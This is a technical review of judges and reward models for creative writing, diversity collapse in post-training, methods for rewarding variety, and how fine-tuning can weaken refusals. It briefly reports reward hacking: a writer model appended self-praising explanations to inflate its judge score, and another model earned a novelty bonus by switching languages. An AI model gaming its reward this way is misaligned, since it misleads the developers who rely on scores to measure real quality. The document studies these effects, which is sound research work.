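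The preferred answers scored well above the rejected ones, averaging 2.9 against 1.6 in English. Most judges still did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

| Kind of judge | Number tested | Average accuracy | Range across models and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| Language models prompted to judge | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3–81.8% |

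A generative reward model, unlike a standard one, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Beyond Correctness* gives a headline figure of 81.8% for these models, which is the English score of the best one. Reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, a test that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. The paper concludes that reward models have mainly learned to detect errors.

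That conclusion is broadly right, but the evidence is more mixed than the averages suggest. One of the four standard reward models, AceMath, was built for mathematics. Another, RM-Mistral, scored 62.6% on the English pairs, almost nine standard errors above chance, so it had learned something about good writing. Two unrelated models also have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out one of the two would raise the average only to 53.5%.

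The paper also reports large differences in accuracy between genres. On Chinese poetry, one standard reward model was right 18.2% of the time and another 81.8%. Those percentages equal 2 and 9 out of 11, so the genre may contain only 11 pairs. If so, a judge that tossed a coin would get two or fewer right, or nine or more, 6.5% of the time. With so many models and genres, some results this extreme would appear by chance.

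The researchers also did not fully control length. The preferred English answers averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. This difference would raise a judge's score if it favored long answers and lower it if it favored short ones.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree about reasoning

Fein and colleagues reached a more hopeful result with LitBench, which uses upvotes to label pairs of stories that people posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. Older posts have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers used a pair only if the story with more upvotes was also the newer one. They also required a clear gap in votes and balanced the lengths, because the winning story had been longer in 65% of pairs.

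The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes on 73% of the test pairs. Reward models trained on LitBench's data reached 78%, even though they had at most 12 billion parameters. But accuracy fell to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained generative reward models to write out their reasoning first. In WritingPreferenceBench, by contrast, the judges that reasoned did best.

| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench |
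|---|---|---|
| Writers | 20 language models | Reddit users |
| Texts | Eight genres, from poems to product manuals | Short stories |
| Source of labels | Annotators using a rubric | Upvotes |
| Pairs | 1,800, for testing only | 2,480 for testing, 43,827 for training |
| Judges trained on matching data | No | Yes |
| Same training with and without reasoning | No | Yes |

The last row accounts for much of the disagreement. LitBench isolates the effect of reasoning by training judges on the same preferences with and without it. WritingPreferenceBench compares finished models that differ in many other ways. Two of its generative reward models had 7 billion parameters and reasoned before scoring, yet one reached 81.8% accuracy in English and the other 56.8%. That 25-point gap is nearly as large as the 29 points the paper attributes to reasoning. Among the 14 prompted judges, reasoning ability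 had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08).

However, LitBench trained its judges to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the upvotes only 70% of the time as a judge. Imitating a less accurate judge's arguments may also mean copying its mistakes. The drop in accuracy from reasoning was smaller in larger models, where accuracy with reasoning rose to 74%. LitBench is therefore evidence against imitating another model's reasoning, and a judge trained to reason through rewards for correct verdicts might do better.

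The labels may matter as well. Annotators with a rubric look for originality, structure and emotional effect, which a judge can discuss one by one, but Reddit voters have no stated criteria. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a joke, and the effect of a joke is hard to argue for point by point. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one model on both kinds of label, with and without reasoning, and test each version on both benchmarks.

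Newer judges have not removed the difficulty. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge configurations, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, on 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Average accuracy was 57.8%. A rubric improved accuracy only for GPT-5.2, made no difference for one other judge and slightly lowered accuracy for the remaining six. On one set of research reports, by contrast, rubrics raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. Rubrics seem to help when a reader can check each item, but much less when the items are qualities such as originality.

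Some verdicts depended on the order of the answers. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two answers, GPT-4o-mini picked a different one on 78.7% of the pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on 10.6%. Consistent verdicts were not necessarily right, since Kimi-K2.6's accuracy was only 55.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked a different answer on 62% of pairs, but its overall accuracy implies that it was right on about 72% of the others. A developer could discard the inconsistent verdicts, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, most pairs would then give no training signal.

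### What a single score does when readers disagree

WritingPreferenceBench kept only pairs on which most annotators agreed. Jiang and colleagues studied the cases that such a rule removes. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended requests, or 18,750 ratings in total. They also collected 12,500 judgements on pairs of answers, with 25 people judging each pair. People often disagreed about which answer was better.

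Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six highly ranked reward models and four model judges. The automatic scores followed the human averages less closely when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed. The researchers conclude that current reward models are built on the assumption that people share a single notion of quality.

Part of this drop would occur even with an unbiased judge. Suppose a judge's score equals the average human rating plus random error, and the error varies as much as the ratings do. The correlation between score and rating is then 0.71. If we keep only answers whose ratings have half the original standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the judge's error is the same size. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that judges are especially bad at scoring contested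 answers.

Reinforcement learning acts on every difference in score, including differences that are only error. When the KL penalty is weak, a small error can make the model produce one of two equally liked stories far more often than the other. The problem is worse if typicality bias makes the errors tend to favour familiar stories.

Averaging also hides stories that divide readers, which someone looking for interesting work might want to find. Few datasets could identify these stories, because a dataset typically has only about three ratings per answer. If half of an audience loves a story and the other half hates it, three readers chosen at random would all agree a quarter of the time, and the story would then look like an undisputed success or failure.

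### Flaws in the measures of variety

Diversity scores can be unreliable too. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can end up measuring length instead. Many vocabulary scores share the Distinct score's bias against long texts. In the paper's data, entropy and the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, were both lower for longer stories. If a developer uses these two scores together to select good and varied stories, both will therefore favour short ones.

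Deshpande and colleagues demonstrated the effect on pairs of five-sentence stories. An existing method that selected for diversity without controlling for length chose preferred stories that were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. When they required the two stories' lengths to be within five words of each other, the average difference fell to about one word. A model trained on the uncontrolled pairs could raise its diversity score by learning to write shorter stories.

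Some measures err in the other direction. Divergent semantic integration, or DSI, averages the distances between the embeddings of the words in a text, and it gives longer stories higher scores. One model could therefore rank as more diverse than another because it writes more. To correct for this, Deshpande and colleagues collected 800,000 stories and ranked each new story only against those with the same number of words. This removes the advantage of length, but they did not ask people whether the higher-ranked stories seemed more varied or more interesting.

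Controlling length within each pair did not stop the trained model's stories from getting longer. The researchers suspect this happened because long pairs made up too much of the training set.

These scores also measure something other than diversity collapse. The type-token ratio is the Distinct score applied to the single words of one text, so it measures variety within one story, and a model that returned the same richly worded story a hundred times would get a high average. One measure also can't safely replace another. Deshpande and colleagues tried easily computed measures as substitutes for entropy, and the type-token ratio came closest, with a correlation of only 0.20.

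Measures that compare several answers can also be exploited. A reward for different wording encourages a model to paraphrase, and the river metaphors show how many ways one idea can be phrased. Embedding distance is harder to exploit this way, but a model could probably raise it by moving story A from a lighthouse to a space station and keeping the plot. The embeddings would differ because the subject differs, but a reader would recognise the same rescue.

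Tests that score each answer separately can completely miss a collapse in diversity. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of testing while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. This is a second-hand report of one case, but the same thing can happen wherever accuracy is averaged over answers, because replacing one correct answer with a copy of another leaves the average unchanged. To detect the loss, a tester has to sample the same prompt several times and compare the results.

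### Models trained against writing judges

Several groups have nevertheless used automatic judges to train language models for creative writing. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model trained with an ordinary reward model can learn to append long explanations of how well its text meets the request, even when the text does not. These explanations raise the score without improving the story.

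They replaced the single score with a generative judge that compares two answers. The judge first writes principles suited to the request, then a critique, and finally a score from 0 to 10 for each answer. In its own training, the judge received a positive reward when it gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen, but the reward was smaller if the gap between the scores was narrow. Unlike in LitBench's approach, the reward depends on the verdict, so the judge does more than imitate another model's arguments.

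The choice of examples limits what such a judge can learn about taste. Jia and colleagues started with about 30,000 pairs of writing samples and used an ordinary reward model to select about 10,000 in which the preferred answer scored high and the other scored much lower. This removes labelling mistakes, but it probably also removes unusual stories that people liked but the reward model scored low. Even on these clearer pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which supplied the first examples of reasoning, matched the human choice regardless of which answer came first in only 500 of 1,000 sampled pairs.

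To train the writer, Jia and colleagues sampled a group of answers to each request, picked one at random and compared the others with it. An answer earned +1 if the judge scored it higher than the chosen one and −1 otherwise. Because the writer's answers were compared with each other, training didn't need a correct answer. The researchers report steady improvement and more resistance to reward hacking than with the ordinary reward model, but they tracked the improvement with another reward model. The training reward also has no term for variety, so a second version of a winning plot earns +1 as readily as a new plot does.

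*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) used a language-model judge that scores each answer 1 or 0. It reports "excellence rates" of 92.4%, 96.6% and 95.0% on three metrics, and generally better results than with a trained reward model. A pass/fail score is harder to inflate by small degrees, but it becomes uninformative once most answers pass. If 95% of answers pass, all eight answers in a group will pass about 66% of the time, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. The judge also gives a competent story the same reward as an exceptional one.

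*RLMR* (2025) mixes a score for subjective qualities, such as originality and emotional expression, with checks on length, format and style. It adjusts the mixture during training because some requests depend more on taste and others on following instructions. The paper reports that people significantly preferred its results to those from older reward strategies. Human preferences are better evidence than a judge's own scores, but preferences for individual texts do not show whether the model has begun to repeat itself.

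According to *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), scorers such as those trained on LitBench offer limited guidance because they cannot explain why one story is better than another. The paper trains a storytelling model with a judge that writes out its reasons. Such explanations can help developers notice when a judge rewards the wrong thing. But if the training algorithm uses only the final score, the explanations help the storytelling model only by making that score more accurate.

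WritingPreferenceBench partially checks this approach against labels from people with expertise in evaluating creative work. Most of the judges it tested agreed with these experts only slightly more often than chance, so a rising score from such a judge is weak evidence that expert readers would see an improvement.

### Could better preference data solve the problem?

Fein and colleagues argue that people's tastes in creative work agree enough for a model to learn them. They point to similar reading lists across university writing courses and to psychological research in which expert writers produced similar rankings of poems and stories. On this view, reward models judge fiction badly because developers have trained them on the wrong data.

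The results partly support this. Small models trained on suitable pairs did better than much larger general-purpose models. Careful selection also mattered more than quantity. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time gave only about 65% accuracy. Another set of 1.03 million pairs, chosen without regard to length, gave about 70% and produced a judge that usually favoured the longer story. The 43,827 pairs that controlled for both posting time and length did better than either set.

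The gain was much smaller on new stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to select the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared these pairs, they preferred the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. The comparison should have been easy, since each pair came from the extremes of 64 stories. The stories may all have been much alike, leaving few differences for the reward model to detect. Another explanation is that picking the highest of 64 scores also picks out stories that the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning would make this overrating a bigger problem, because it searches through far more answers.

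The 78% also measures agreement with only one audience, Reddit's users. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that these users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people upvote for social as well as literary reasons. They do not report how often one group of readers would predict another group's votes, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 22% a better judge could get right.

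Collecting more comparisons between single stories would improve a reward model's estimate of quality but would not teach it about repetition. Readers can correctly judge two stories equally good, but training on that judgement would not discourage a model from producing both. Developers could instead ask readers to choose between two batches of stories written for the same prompt, so that the labels would cover variety as well as quality. These labels would take longer to collect. At 550 words per story, the average length in LitBench, a reader would have to read 1,100 words to compare two stories and 4,400 to compare two batches of four.

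## Training objectives that reward variety

A program can estimate how unusual an answer is within a batch, so developers can reward variety without asking people to read whole batches. Researchers have used such estimates to choose preference pairs and to calculate the reward. Others have changed the distribution that training aims for, or the example texts that the model imitates. These methods usually raise measured variety, often with little loss of measured quality. It is less clear that readers would find the resulting stories different in ways that matter to them.

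### Choosing a rare answer as the winner

When developers apply DPO to a model's own answers, they commonly pair the answer with the highest reward against the one with the lowest. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss but changed the pairs. Their method, DivPO, follows these steps for each prompt:

1. Sample many answers and score each one with a reward model.
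2. Put the answers whose scores lie within a set share, ρ, of the top of the range into one pool, and those within the same share of the bottom into another.
3. Take the most unusual answer in the top pool as the winner and the most typical answer in the bottom pool as the loser.
4. Train on this pair with the usual loss.

One version counts an answer as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, and another does so if its words are rare in the pool. In a third version, a larger language model picks the most and least unusual answers.

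Of the four lighthouse stories from earlier, A and B share a plot and score 8 for quality, C (the lamp that went out years ago) scores 7, and D (random words) scores 1. With ρ at 10%, only A and B reach the top pool. At 20%, the cut-off drops to 6.6, so C joins them and wins because it differs most from the others. D is the loser in both cases. Since ρ never exceeds 50%, a high-scoring stock plot can't be the loser, so it becomes less likely only when other answers gain probability.

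The largest gains came on a task without this limitation. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times for a random persona with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. More than 10% of the original model's personas were called Astrid. The reward checked only the format, so all valid personas scored 1 and were in both pools. A training pair could therefore have a rare persona as the preferred answer and a common one as the rejected answer. Valid answers contained an average of about 1,100 different values per attribute for the original model, 850 after DPO and 5,400 after DivPO, in runs that generated new pairs throughout training. The number of different values was 8.5% of valid answers after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO, a sixfold increase. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference between these two figures in percentage points.

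The researchers first trained models to list five keywords for a story title. DivPO with ρ at 30% produced keywords that were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, while the reward model's score fell by 6.4%. The original Llama model then wrote a one-paragraph story from each set of keywords, 16 per title, and the gains in variety were much smaller for these stories.

| Training of the keyword model | Different words in the stories | Reward model's score |
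|---|---|---|
| None | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

With ρ at 30%, stories based on DivPO's keywords contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's. The same untrained model wrote every story, so this experiment shows that varied keywords lead to somewhat more varied wording, not that DivPO can train a model to write more varied stories.

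DivPO uses only one pair per prompt from all the answers it samples. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung et al., 2025) instead weights the training loss by deviation, which is how much an answer differs from others to the same prompt. It applies these weights to DPO and to ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) classes this approach as a "soft" variant of DivPO. With a soft weight, an unusual answer can count for more without being the most unusual in its pool.

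### Multiplying quality by difference in meaning

Rare words and low probabilities don't reliably show whether an answer differs in meaning from others, so Li and colleagues trained a classifier on human judgements of whether two answers to a prompt mean the same thing. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers to a prompt and uses the classifier to group them by meaning. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group. DARLING multiplies this score by the reward model's quality score and uses the product as the reward in a modified version of GRPO.

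The table shows the method applied to the four lighthouse stories, assuming the classifier groups A with B. Each advantage is a story's reward minus the batch average, because DARLING leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Story | Quality | Diversity | Product | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage from the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2/3 | 5.33 | +2.00 | +0.67 |
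| B | 8 | 2/3 | 5.33 | +2.00 | +0.67 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 7.00 | +1.00 | +2.33 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −5.00 | −3.67 |

If the reward is quality alone, the plot shared by A and B gets a combined push of +4 and C gets +1. If the reward is the product, C gets a bigger push than A and B together, and training still pushes the nonsense down hardest.

Adding the two scores would require choosing how much weight to give diversity, and too much would rank the nonsense above A. Multiplication seems to avoid this choice, and Li and colleagues prefer it partly for that reason. However, the product depends on where the quality scale starts. A reward model based on Bradley–Terry learns only the differences between quality scores, so adding 20 to every score would not change its predictions. The products would then be 18.7 for A and B, 27 for C and 21 for D, and the nonsense would again score higher than A.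 When quality scores are negative, the product also favours bad answers that repeat one another. An answer with a quality of −6 gets a reward of −6 if it is unique, but −4 if its diversity score is 2/3.

Li and colleagues found little difference between adding the two scores and multiplying them, once they had put both on a common scale before adding. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 5.23 distinct answers per prompt when trained with the added scores and 5.49 with the multiplied scores. Training for the main comparison used 10,000 chat prompts. GPT-4o judged the responses for the win rates below, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the creative writing.

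| Model and training | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| Llama 8B, DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| Llama 70B, before | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1261 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1531 |

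DARLING beat GRPO on both quality and variety at both model sizes. DivPO kept more variety than GRPO, but less than the model had before training, and its win rate was lower than GRPO's. Much of DARLING's gain depends on not dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. The 8B model gave only 3.35 distinct answers when the researchers kept that step. When all the answers to a prompt have similar scores, dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies differences that may be only noise in the reward model.

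The count of distinct answers is not a fully independent test, because it comes from NoveltyBench, a benchmark whose classifier was trained on the same human labels as the one in DARLING's reward. A version that rewarded new 4-grams instead had similar win rates but only 3.59 distinct answers. Rewarding differences in meaning therefore clearly raised this count, but it is less certain that readers would see the same advantage.

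In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and says there is no need to explain the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, its answers were more varied (Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again), but it followed the request less closely, giving a long justification each time.

DARLING also helped with mathematics. On four competitions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 26.9% on pass@1 and 61.0% on pass@128, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% under GRPO. Rewarding new 4-grams lowered pass@1 to 22.5%. The model often earned that bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

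### Correcting the target of training

Under a KL penalty, the optimal model inherits the reference model's preferences among equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues proposed a correction called MARA, short for Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. In each batch, it picks an anchor z, the answer with the highest reference probability among those whose reward reaches a threshold τ. It leaves rewards below τ alone and replaces every other reward with

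new r(y) = r(z) + β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(new r(y)/β) = π_ref(z) × exp(r(z)/β).

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so every answer above the threshold gets the same probability. The change in reward can be very small. In the earlier mathematics example, the model used algebra 30% of the time and a proof by contradiction 1% of the time. If β is 0.01 and correct answers earn 1, MARA raises the reward for the proof by contradiction to only 1.034, which is enough to make the two methods equally likely at the optimum.

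That example treats each method as one answer, but a plot can appear in many texts. If the storm plot has 1,000 acceptable versions and the dead-lamp plot has ten, giving every version the same probability means that 99% of the stories are about the storm. MARA also makes a story that barely passes the quality threshold as likely as the best one.

An experiment with molecules suggests that the difference between varied texts and varied kinds of text matters in practice. On one drug-design task, MARA found an average of 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. But MARA found an average of 59 broadly different structures, compared with 67 for the standard method, with standard deviations of 8 and 3 across five runs.

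GX-Chen and colleagues also used MARA in their chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B. They set the threshold for each batch from the higher rewards in that batch. They built MARA on RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, so RLOO is the closest baseline.

| Training | Training reward | Reward from another model | Distinct answers | Mean embedding distance |
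|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

GX-Chen and colleagues summarize MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality. The forward version's results support this, since it leads RLOO by about twice the standard error in both distinct answers and the second model's reward. The reverse version's lead in distinct answers is smaller than the standard error. Neither version restored the model's embedding distance from before training, and the reverse version had the lowest distance in the table. The test therefore gives modest evidence that MARA produces more distinct answers, but no evidence that it widens their spread of meaning.

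In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) correct for how often an answer appears during training rather than for its reference probability. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. They set a minimum for that share so that a very rare outcome can't dominate the update.

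In the earlier group, five samples gave correct answer A, two gave correct answer B and one was wrong. With scaling, each A gets a reward of 1.6, each B gets 4 and the wrong answer gets 0. The average is 2, so A's advantage is −0.4 and B's is +2. Training therefore makes A less likely even though it is correct, which stops a lead it gained by chance from growing. The probabilities settle when each is proportional to the outcome's reward before scaling.

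The results on puzzles with several valid answers were strong. Recovery is the share of all valid answers that appear in the trained model's samples.

| Puzzle | Recovery with GRPO | Recovery with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

On the causal puzzles, recovery also ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the minimum share. Like an outcome-count bonus, the method needs outcomes that recur. In a group of eight different stories, each would have a share of one-eighth and every reward would simply grow eightfold. A developer would first have to group the stories by meaning, as DARLING does. Making probability proportional to reward can also preserve a lot of bad writing. If one good plot scores 8 and each of 100 kinds of nonsense scores 1, the nonsense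 gets 93% of the probability.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMPO, a method that adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of answers, DMPO computes target probabilities proportional to exp(r/α), where α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. The second loss is the average squared difference between these targets and the model's relative probabilities for the same answers, which are calculated from the average log probability per token so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Two answers with equal rewards have equal targets, so the loss penalises a model that strongly favours one of them.

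DMPO's solutions to hard routing and packing problems came closer to the best known ones than GRPO's did, scoring 43.9% compared with 40.1% on the paper's measure of solution quality. Accuracy in mathematics also rose by 2.0%. These are indirect signs of better exploration, because they measure how good the solutions were, not how much they differed. The paper attributes the collapse to reverse KL, which conflicts with GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis. But DMPO changes the target itself, so it may help even if the paper's explanation is wrong.

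### Marking where a text should diverge

Training examples can also teach a model when to depart from its usual answer. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) starts from BACo, an earlier method in which a base model and its post-trained version generate text together. The post-trained model supplies punctuation and any token that is easy to predict, and the base model supplies the token where many continuations are plausible.

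The researchers used BACo to write three answers to each of 4,000 writing prompts. They marked the passages that came from the base model and those where the base and post-trained models gave nearly the same probability. They then fine-tuned the post-trained model on these 12,000 examples. The finished model inserts the markers as it writes, so it can switch between the two models' styles without running a second model.

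The table shows each model's results on story prompts before and after this training. GPT-5-mini rated coherence and relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5, and a reward model trained on human preferences rated the writing from 1 to 10.

| Model | Vendi score | Coherence | Relevance | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.91 → 4.75 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.68 → 4.17 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
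| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.36 → 3.36 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.26 → 3.93 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.52 → 3.29 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

The Vendi score rose for every model, but the paper's claim that quality did not suffer is too strong. Coherence and relevance fell for all five models, relevance by as much as 0.75 points, so some of the added variety may come from stories that follow the request less closely. The writing score rose for four models, though it fell by more than a point for Qwen3 32B.

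The markers seem to help. When Sahu and colleagues trained on the same texts without them, the Llama model's Vendi score was 3.98 instead of 4.75. Qwen3 32B was again an exception, with a slightly higher Vendi score without the markers. Coherence was lower without them for every model, usually by a wide margin.

Another approach adds annotations to the fine-tuning data to help preserve the range of meanings. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in semantic diversity between post-trained and base models on stories. Ordinary SFT reduced diversity more in larger models, while models trained with annotations became more varied with size on two of the four benchmarks. The paper also reports no loss of accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These results are encouraging because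 models such as Olmo 3's Think line lose most of their variety during SFT, before any of the reward-based methods could have an effect.

### Stories that differ in words but not in shape

Two stories can have different settings, characters and wording but still follow the same emotional arc, the pattern of rising and falling feeling over a story. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper listed by the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examined emotional arcs and types of opening in stories from models that had gone through diversity-preserving training. It found that variety in both still collapsed. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies hidden preferences in the reward signal.

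The diversity scores used in training can miss such repetition. If a model's stories about a lighthouse, a space station and a bakery all move from loneliness to reconciliation, DARLING's classifier might still put them in three groups, and they would then be scored as fully diverse. If the reward model scores hopeful endings slightly higher, the diversity score would not discourage the model from using one every time.

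CREATIVEINSTRUCT offers some evidence that training can change a story's structure. Sahu and colleagues had a language model reduce each story to a graph of characters, places and events, with the names removed, and estimate how many edits would turn one graph into another. After training, the average distance between stories rose for all five models, from 0.37 to 0.55 for Llama. This is consistent with the finding about emotional arcs, because different events can produce the same sequence of feelings. The distances are a language model's estimates, but Sahu and colleagues found that an exact calculation, which takes more computation, gave comparable results.

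The evidence for better creative writing comes mostly from small models and automatic judges.

| Method | Creative test | Model size | Judge of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Keywords and one-paragraph stories | 8B | Reward model |
| DARLING | Chat prompts and creative writing | 8B and 70B | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| MARA | Open-ended chat prompts | 1.7B | Two reward models |
| CREATIVEINSTRUCT | Short stories | 7B to 32B | GPT-5-mini, reward model and three people |

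The papers on inverse probability scaling and DMPO did not test creative writing. Automatic judges of fiction are unreliable, and for the methods in the table, this matters most when the claim is that quality stayed the same, because a judge that can hardly tell a good story from a competent one will also find little difference between two training methods.

Sahu and colleagues ran the only human comparison among these creative tests. Three students with backgrounds in language technology compared batches of five-sentence stories side by side, with five stories from each of two versions of Llama, so they could notice repetition that a judge of single stories would miss. Across 50 prompts, they rated the CREATIVEINSTRUCT batch as more creative 70.3% of the time and more diverse 57.4% of the time, though the paper does not mark the diversity result as statistically significant. Their judgements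 of quality agreed less often than chance would predict, so the researchers left quality out of the human results, and the study can't show that readers thought the writing was as good.

DivPO, DARLING and CREATIVEINSTRUCT all started from models that had already been post-trained, which also limits their claims. DARLING preserved the variety of an instruction-tuned Llama (5.49 distinct answers, compared with 5.28 before), but that model may have been much less varied than the original base model. A fuller test would train one base model through every stage, with and without these methods, then ask readers to compare batches of complete stories.

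### Do laboratories lack a motive?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay about models from around 2024, that the technical difficulty is overstated because solutions already exist and only the motivation is missing. Poets and fiction writers are a small market, while programming is more lucrative and closer to the interests of people who work in AI laboratories. Benchmarks also score answers one at a time, so a model that repeats itself does not lower its score.

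Gwern gives two examples of companies that acted once they saw a problem. Suno, which generates songs, replaced the model behind its monotonous rhyming lyrics with a better fine-tuned one. Midjourney, which generates images, gave users ways to weaken its recognizable house style and added some personalization. The examples show that developers can improve a product's style when they decide to. They are weaker evidence about diversity collapse, because Gwern relies on his own impression of the results, and better lyrics can still resemble one another. Giving users controls, as Midjourney did, is also easier than training a model to vary its answers well without guidance.

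The simplicity of the newer methods partly supports Gwern's argument. MARA changes only a few lines of a standard training algorithm, and DivPO only requires choosing different preference pairs. But motivation alone would not solve the measurement problem. Gwern calls for new automatic benchmarks and proposes many. In one, a model repeatedly expands a summary into a story and then summarizes the story, and its score is the number of rounds before it starts to repeat itself. Many of the others rely on embeddings or on language models as judges, and he warns that some judges might rate a badly distorted story as an improvement. If laboratories competed on such tests, they could end up with models whose output varies only in ways the tests can detect.

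Researchers at Meta led the work on both DivPO and DARLING and published DARLING's code, so at least one large AI developer is interested in the problem. But publishing a method is a much smaller commitment than using it in a widely available model.

Laboratories may also have a commercial reason to care about variety outside fiction. DARLING's gains in mathematics suggest that a model that tries more approaches can learn more from reinforcement learning. Sahu and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3 8B, where reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one mathematics test by 5 points when it started from the CREATIVEINSTRUCT model, but by only 0.6 points when it started from the ordinary one. On another test, both models gained 3.5 points. A laboratory that wants better reasoning might therefore adopt these methods without caring about stories. But it would be training for variety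 in solving problems, and a model can learn several ways to prove a theorem and still open every story the same way.

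## How changed weights alter safety behaviour

A model uses largely the same weights to write a story and to refuse a dangerous request, so training that makes its stories more varied can also change its refusals. A safety regression is a loss of safe behaviour that an earlier checkpoint had. Even harmless training data can cause one, although its size varies widely and is difficult to measure.

### Why training on one task affects another

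The loss in supervised fine-tuning depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the example answers. If the examples are all stories, the loss is the same whether the model refuses every dangerous request or none of them.

We can estimate the side effect of one small training step. Let g_story be the gradient of the loss on stories, which shows how that loss responds to each weight, and let g_refusal be the same for the loss on refusals. A step of size η changes the refusal loss by about

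−η × (g_story · g_refusal).

As a side effect, refusals become more likely if the product in brackets is positive and less likely if it is negative. A loss that covers only stories does nothing to prevent the decrease.

Refusals may also be unusually easy to disturb. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises research that traces safe behaviour to the first few tokens of an answer and to a small share of the weights. Models usually refuse after opening with an apology and help after opening with agreement. If training lowered the chance of a refusing opening from 95% to 75%, refusals would fall by about as much, even if the model continued each opening as before. Other research in the summary describes a tendency for models to drift back towards what they learned in pre-training, which used far more data than safety training did.

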